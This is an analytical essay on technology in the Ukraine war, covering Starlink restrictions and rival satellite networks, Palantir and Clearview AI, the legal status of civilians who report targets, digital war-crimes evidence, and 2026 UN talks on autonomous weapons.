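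The two sides disagree about what happened in November. Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, reported that a Ukrainian official claimed every Starshield mission was failing by the third day, while SpaceX said "there has been no change". President Zelensky said that SpaceX had blamed a technical issue and that Ukraine did not believe it. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place. One said the limits "can slow us down, make our work harder", which falls short of total failure. The official's figure may therefore be too high, but the soldiers' accounts make it hard to believe that nothing had changed.

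If the reports about the White House are right, Feldstein identified the danger correctly but expected it to come from Musk rather than the government. His short-term remedies would have moved control from Musk to Washington, and in October Washington apparently used that control to pressure Ukraine. Nationalising Starlink would have made such pressure easier to apply. More American competitors might not have helped either, because a president who can restrict one American network can presumably restrict another. Musk still has some discretion over the civilian service. In October he accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using it for lethal attacks, and said this "loophole" was now closed.

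### Has anyone caught up?

Starlink's lead in satellites has grown since Feldstein called for competitors. Starlink had 6,281 in orbit in July 2024 and has since passed 10,000, more than all other working satellites combined, according to Scientific American's *It’s time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations*. In 2024 Feldstein ranked Eutelsat's OneWeb, a Franco-British network, a distant second with just over 630 satellites. OneWeb still had only a little over 600 in October 2026.

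OneWeb is also less convenient for soldiers. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, describes heavy terminals that cost as much as $10,000 and a newer portable model that still weighs about nine kilograms. A Starlink terminal fits in a backpack and takes a soldier minutes to set up.

Most of the other projects are further behind. Amazon's network had 27 satellites in orbit in 2025, by The Dispatch's count, and in November 2026 SatNews listed an upcoming launch of 40. The European Union's IRIS² network should eventually have 348, but the first will probably not launch until 2029. Canada's Telesat Lightspeed has a CA$2.3 billion contract, and *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) discusses it as an alternative for Ukraine. Russia has launched more than 30 satellites for the Rassvet network.

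Ukraine has begun to build its own satellite network. The Ukrainian company HIMERA and the Danish company GomSpace announced in October that they had successfully tested the first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network. The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia have agreed with Ukraine's defence ministry to explore another, and expect the first satellites of their broader programme to launch in 2028. For now Ukraine has to improvise. At the start of December, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that it was finding ways to work around Starlink.

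Several of these rivals still depend on Musk's SpaceX for launches. HIMERA and GomSpace's satellite went up on a SpaceX rocket, and Eutelsat booked SpaceX to launch 32 replacement satellites for OneWeb. This dependence is milder because SpaceX cannot slow down another company's satellite once it is in orbit, though it can refuse to launch one or raise the launch price.

Starlink's lead fits poorly with Feldstein's claim that fast followers always catch up. He applied that idea to satellites in 2024, when he wrote of China's ambitions that "no technological lead is safe". The Chinese company Qianfan had just launched its first 18 satellites and hoped to have more than 600 by the end of 2025. But Starlink launched its first satellites in 2019, and seven years later Europe has nothing comparable, despite strong reasons to want it. Feldstein's explanation of Starlink's lead suggests that rivals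 are held back by the need for frequent, affordable launches, and he noted that China would have to develop low-cost reusable rockets to compete. Infrastructure on this scale seems to spread much more slowly than the drones that use it, since a workshop can copy a quadcopter from cheap parts.

### Palantir and Clearview AI

Palantir, an American data company founded in 2003, sells software that combines information from many sources. In Ukraine these include satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, which officers would otherwise have to compare separately. With the software, an officer can check a vehicle in a satellite image against a recent drone video. The software also helps officers choose what to strike.

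Palantir has claimed that its software drives most of the targeting in Ukraine. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, an article in the Carnegie collection, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) caution that there is limited independent verification of this. Palantir has a commercial reason to make the claim, because it can advertise products used in a real war as battle-tested. Bienvenue and colleagues also doubt that militaries like Ukraine's have the technical skills to judge such heavily marketed products.

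Clearview AI, also American, sells software that searches for a face from an uploaded photograph among billions of pictures the company has copied from websites and social media. Officials can use it to identify a dead soldier or a suspect. TIME reported in late 2023 that more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies were using it, and that it had helped them identify some 230,000 Russians. That is very wide use for one foreign company's product. The 230,000 figure does not show how many of the matches were correct, and mistakes would matter most where officials used a match to detain someone.

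Feldstein has said little about Palantir's or Clearview's role in the war. He and Ford mention Palantir once in their introduction to the Carnegie collection, as an example of a wider trend, and he does not seem to have commented at length on Clearview's work in Ukraine.

### Do these companies weaken the state?

Bienvenue and colleagues argue more broadly that armies' reliance on private technology is moving authority away from states. They say armies used to define a problem and then invite companies to solve it, but companies now increasingly tell armies what the modern battlefield should look like and offer products to match.

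They accept that states have always bought weapons from private firms, and that makers of conventional arms such as Lockheed Martin have long had shareholders. A software company, however, keeps control of its product after the sale. An army can drive a tank without asking the manufacturer, but it needs the company to keep providing a data platform or satellite connection, and may not be able to see how the product works. Bienvenue and colleagues also worry that the interests of these firms' investors can diverge from those of the state that relies on the product. American private investors have put nearly $130 billion into defence technology since 2021.

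Feldstein and Ford summarise the article approvingly but in slightly milder terms. They write that the firms are "renegotiating" the state's control over military power and blurring the boundary between state and market authority. Ford is also one of the article's five authors, so their approval is not independent support.

The same article provides much of the opposing case. When Russia invaded, Ukraine's armed forces could not manage essential intelligence tasks, and private companies provided tools that the government was too slow to build or could not supply at scale. By February 2024, at least 18 American technology companies were supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilian needs. Marketplace recounted that Musk sent Starlink terminals after the invasion to keep the country connected to the internet. Ukraine did not give up much control by accepting them, because it would have lost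 its communications otherwise.

States can also limit companies' power. Ukraine banned official use of the messaging service Telegram in September 2024 because Russia could intercept or exploit data from it. It also built Delta, a system that began as a digital map of the battlefield. Most of the Ukrainian military now uses it, from front-line soldiers to top commanders. Bienvenue and colleagues see Delta partly as an attempt to keep such systems under Ukrainian control. If so, its success weakens their argument, at least for software.

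The Pentagon pays for much of what SpaceX does. It has spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield, and is Starshield's largest customer. Farrell and Newman (2023) wrote that businesses now often control resources that armies used to own, and this is true of Starlink. But if the White House did order the October limits, a government still decided how an army could use SpaceX's satellites.

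A company's power therefore depends largely on how hard it is to replace. Ukraine could write its own battlefield software during the war, so it has some choice about how much to rely on Palantir. But it could not launch thousands of satellites, so whoever controlled Starlink and Starshield had great power over Ukraine's drones. In 2022 that was Musk, and in October 2026 it was probably the White House.

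## What happens to the laws of war when civilians and software join the fighting?

Starlink gave civilians as well as soldiers reliable internet access. In his December 2022 essay, Feldstein argued that this access let ordinary Ukrainians help the army from their phones, and that this raised two legal problems. Civilians who help with an attack may lose their protection from being attacked. The photos and videos they record may help convict war criminals, but only if investigators handle them well. He thought international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how force may be used, had not kept up with these changes.

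### How civilians joined in

Before the invasion, Ukrainians used a government app called Diia to renew permits, pay parking tickets and report potholes. The government then let people use it to send geotagged photos and videos of Russian forces and to report suspected saboteurs and collaborators. Intelligence officials used a map of these reports to plan defence and counterstrikes. "We really urge citizens to do it," Gulsana Mamediieva of the Ministry of Digital Transformation told Feldstein. He describes Diia itself as taking the reports, but the legal question would be the same if a separate tool took them and used Diia only to check people's identity.

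Feldstein's most striking case is Voznesensk, a southern town of 35,000 people, where volunteers' messages helped gunners find Russian tanks in March 2022. The Russians fled, leaving behind nearly 30 of their 43 vehicles and a wrecked helicopter gunship. He does not try to separate the volunteers' contribution from that of the gunners and other defenders, so the case shows that such messages can help win a battle but not how much they help.

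Other volunteers attacked Russian computer systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister of digital transformation, created the "IT Army" by tweeting a link to a Telegram group. His first post there listed 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites as targets. Feldstein puts the group's size at over 400,000 volunteers from Ukraine and abroad, though he does not say how many took part in attacks. More than 1,000 civilians also flew drones to watch Russian forces and reported what they saw to artillery units.

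### When may an army attack a civilian?

Under the principle of distinction, armies must tell civilians from combatants and attack only military objectives. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack, but only "for such time as" the participation lasts. Lawyers disagree about what counts as a direct part. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance that is not settled law but carries a lot of weight. It sets three tests, and an act must pass all of them to count as direct participation in hostilities:

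- Threshold of harm: the act has adverse military consequences.
- Direct causation: no more than one causal step separates the act from the harm.
- Belligerent nexus: the act is designed to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another.

Suppose a woman in an occupied town photographs a Russian tank from her window and sends the picture and its location to a Ukrainian artillery unit, which opens fire at once. Her act passes the first test because it helps destroy a tank, and the second because the gunners act directly on her information. The third test depends on what the act is designed to do, not on what she is thinking, and sending a tank's position to enemy gunners is designed to help Ukraine and hurt Russia. She is taking a direct part in hostilities, so Russian soldiers may lawfully attack her while she does it.

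Suppose her neighbour sends a photo of the same tank, but a planning team analyses it first and later passes the target to a strike team. The harm and purpose are the same, but the analysis adds a causal step, so the neighbour fails the second test and keeps full protection.

The two residents did the same thing, and neither they nor a Russian soldier watching from the street could know how the army would use the photo. Anyone who sent a sighting through Diia was in this position, because officers might act on a report immediately or much later. Timing is also a difficulty, because civilians lose protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. A photo takes seconds to send, so the woman's loss of protection should be very short, and a soldier who shoots her the next morning in revenge has attacked a protected civilian.

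The civilian drone operators are an easier case than the hackers, because they passed live information to units that were about to fire. Feldstein thinks hackers who disabled Russian infrastructure might qualify, but someone would have to prove that each attack passed all three tests. Taking a bank's website offline for an afternoon would probably fail the first test.

### Objections to the Red Cross guidance

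Feldstein cites critics who think the guidance defines harm too narrowly because it leaves out acts that only strengthen an army. A civilian who builds roadside bombs keeps full protection, which is lost only by those who lay the bombs or directly help to lay them. Critics object to the one-step rule on similar grounds, because it protects people who supply an army with the fuel, money or electricity it needs to fight. By the same reasoning, a volunteer who assembles attack drones in a workshop is not a direct participant, though the workshop may well be a lawful target.

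Accepting either objection would widen the group of civilians whom an enemy may attack. The narrow tests produce odd results, but they err on the side of protecting people, which is presumably why the Red Cross chose them. Feldstein asks for "greater clarity" without saying how he would settle the matter. A clear rule that exposed every drone builder and fundraiser to attack would be worse for Ukrainian civilians than the current unclear one.

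The nexus test is hard to apply when an armed group fights Russia without taking Ukraine's side, because it is unclear whether its members are supporting a party to the conflict. Feldstein raises the same question about Ukrainians who act spontaneously or with partisans who have no formal tie to the army. He explains the test as requiring a person to belong to an organised armed group. That seems too strict, because the three tests exist to judge civilians who belong to no such group. A lone resident who helps Ukrainian gunners is supporting Ukraine even if she hasn't joined a group.

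### Has the line between civilian and combatant collapsed?

In 2022 Feldstein wrote of blurred lines and "significant ambiguities". His language was stronger by December 2025, when he and Ford wrote that the boundary between soldier and civilian has "eroded". They refer to a world in which "civilians become combatants" and see a "deeper failure" of the laws of war to keep up. They ask whether civilians who fly drones or provide targeting data are "lawful combatants or illegitimate participants".

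Aurel Sari wrote the collection's article on law. According to the editors' summary, Sari accepts that digital measures have added speed and scale to conventional force, but denies that they have fully collapsed the divide between combatants and civilians. Sari worries that, because states do not agree on how the existing rules apply, legal argument may become another way of carrying on the conflict.

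Sari's view fits Feldstein's own 2022 analysis better than the later language does. An enemy may attack a combatant at almost any time, but the woman with the photo is still a civilian and loses her protection only while she takes part. The law already has a category for her. The difficulty is deciding who falls into it, often within seconds and with little information. Jethro Norman, another contributor, sees more change in the categories. Norman studies foreign volunteers who come to Ukraine with technical skills instead of combat experience, and thinks they are "potentially redefining" the boundary.

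For people living near Russian troops, the practical danger may matter more than their legal status. Jack McDonald's article in the same collection notes that any civilian with a smartphone can now pass targeting data to distant forces almost instantly. McDonald warns that informants may make themselves targets and that armies may break the law in responding to them. The second risk extends to people who have never reported anything, because a soldier who knows that someone in the town is sending coordinates, but not who, may treat everyone holding a phone as a threat.

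Governments that encourage civilians to take part therefore put them in more danger, whatever their status under the legal tests. Kristin Ljungkvist raises the protection of civilians as a problem for Sweden, which is rebuilding its Cold War system of "total defence". Feldstein does not discuss whether Ukraine should have warned people about the risk when it urged them to report. Ukraine was fighting for survival and had good reason to ask for help, but giving a warning would have been a small burden.

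### Phones as evidence

The same phones have produced what Feldstein calls a "trove" of material for war crimes trials. Ordinary people store photos and videos of abuses, and volunteer investigators search online to verify atrocities and identify those responsible. He called the early results encouraging: Ukrainian prosecutors were reportedly investigating over 21,000 alleged war crimes, and in May 2022 a court sentenced the first Russian soldier to stand trial. But he does not say how much digital evidence contributed to the investigations or the trial, so these results only weakly support its value.

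He says much more about what can go wrong, and describes several kinds of bias:

- Algorithmic bias: investigators often find material by searching social media, where companies design the ranking largely to make money. A relevant video may never appear in the results.
- Automation bias: people may trust software that picks out objects in thousands of videos more than a human analyst, even when it is no more accurate.
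- Confirmation bias: an investigator with an early theory, and far too much footage to watch, may notice what supports the theory and miss what contradicts it.

Cameras also record some crimes better than others. A passer-by can film a killing or a burning house, but torture and starvation mostly happen out of sight. Feldstein fears that prosecutors will favour the most visible crimes over the worst ones. This seems the hardest of the problems to fix, because better software cannot help when nobody filmed the crime. Investigators would need witnesses, medical records and searches of detention sites as well.

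Publishing footage can also endanger the person who filmed it. A journalist quoted in a 2021 Stanley Center report held back a video of a missile strike in the Middle East because viewers could have worked out which window it was filmed from. Early in the invasion, Google turned off live traffic information in Maps over concerns that Russia could use it for targeting, although the same information might have helped Ukrainians find a clear road out.

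Then the evidence has to survive until a trial, which may be years away. Feldstein notes that YouTube removed 7,872,684 videos in three months of 2020, 93% of them through automatic filtering, and says many could have contained essential information. That is probably too strong, because the figure covers every kind of rule-breaking video and predates the invasion. It shows how quickly evidence could disappear, but not how much did. He proposes building on the Berkeley Protocol, a set of standards for open-source investigations, using what investigators have learned in Ukraine.

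### Can states agree on rules for military AI?

Feldstein turned from civilians to weapons in a January 2024 article, "AI in war: Can advanced military technologies be tamed before it's too late?" The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) summarised it as an urgent call for countries to agree on common rules for developing, deploying and using new military technology. By 2026 he thought this unlikely, calling the prospect of an international agreement to limit such technologies "vanishingly small" in a line from *Bytes and Bullets* quoted by Kirkus Reviews. The two positions are compatible, but the book is more pessimistic than the article's title, which left open whether these technologies could be tamed.

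The existing laws of war apply to human decisions, which is one reason to want new rules. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that they cannot deal properly with weapons whose software picks the target, and that such weapons have already killed soldiers near Bakhmut and civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Feldstein and Ford raise the same problem in asking who is responsible for deaths that semi-autonomous systems cause. But choosing an area and launching drones into it is still a human decision, and the principle of distinction applies to it. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the Bakhmut attack that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Responsibility is harder to assign when the software hits something its operators did not choose or expect.

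Governments had a chance to act in November 2026, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The 1980 convention has five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

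Most of the important concessions came on the last night of the talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters also describes hours of overnight argument over a few words.

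Even so, the new mandate goes a little further than the old one. In 2023 the members asked an expert group only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Now they are to draft the instrument by 2028. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding or whether it will prohibit any weapons. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

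Feldstein's forecast still looks right if he meant binding limits that the main military powers accept. It looks too pessimistic if a non-binding text would count, since states have now agreed to write something and Russia could accept a document that does not restrict it. The talks also cover less than he called for in 2024, because they are about autonomous weapons, which do not include software that recommends targets to a human officer. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe a separate new UN forum for military uses of AI more generally.

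Some observers told Reuters that states should consider leaving the consensus process and starting another. The 100 or so countries that want binding rules could then write a treaty without Russia's agreement. But the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, which would almost certainly not include Russia.
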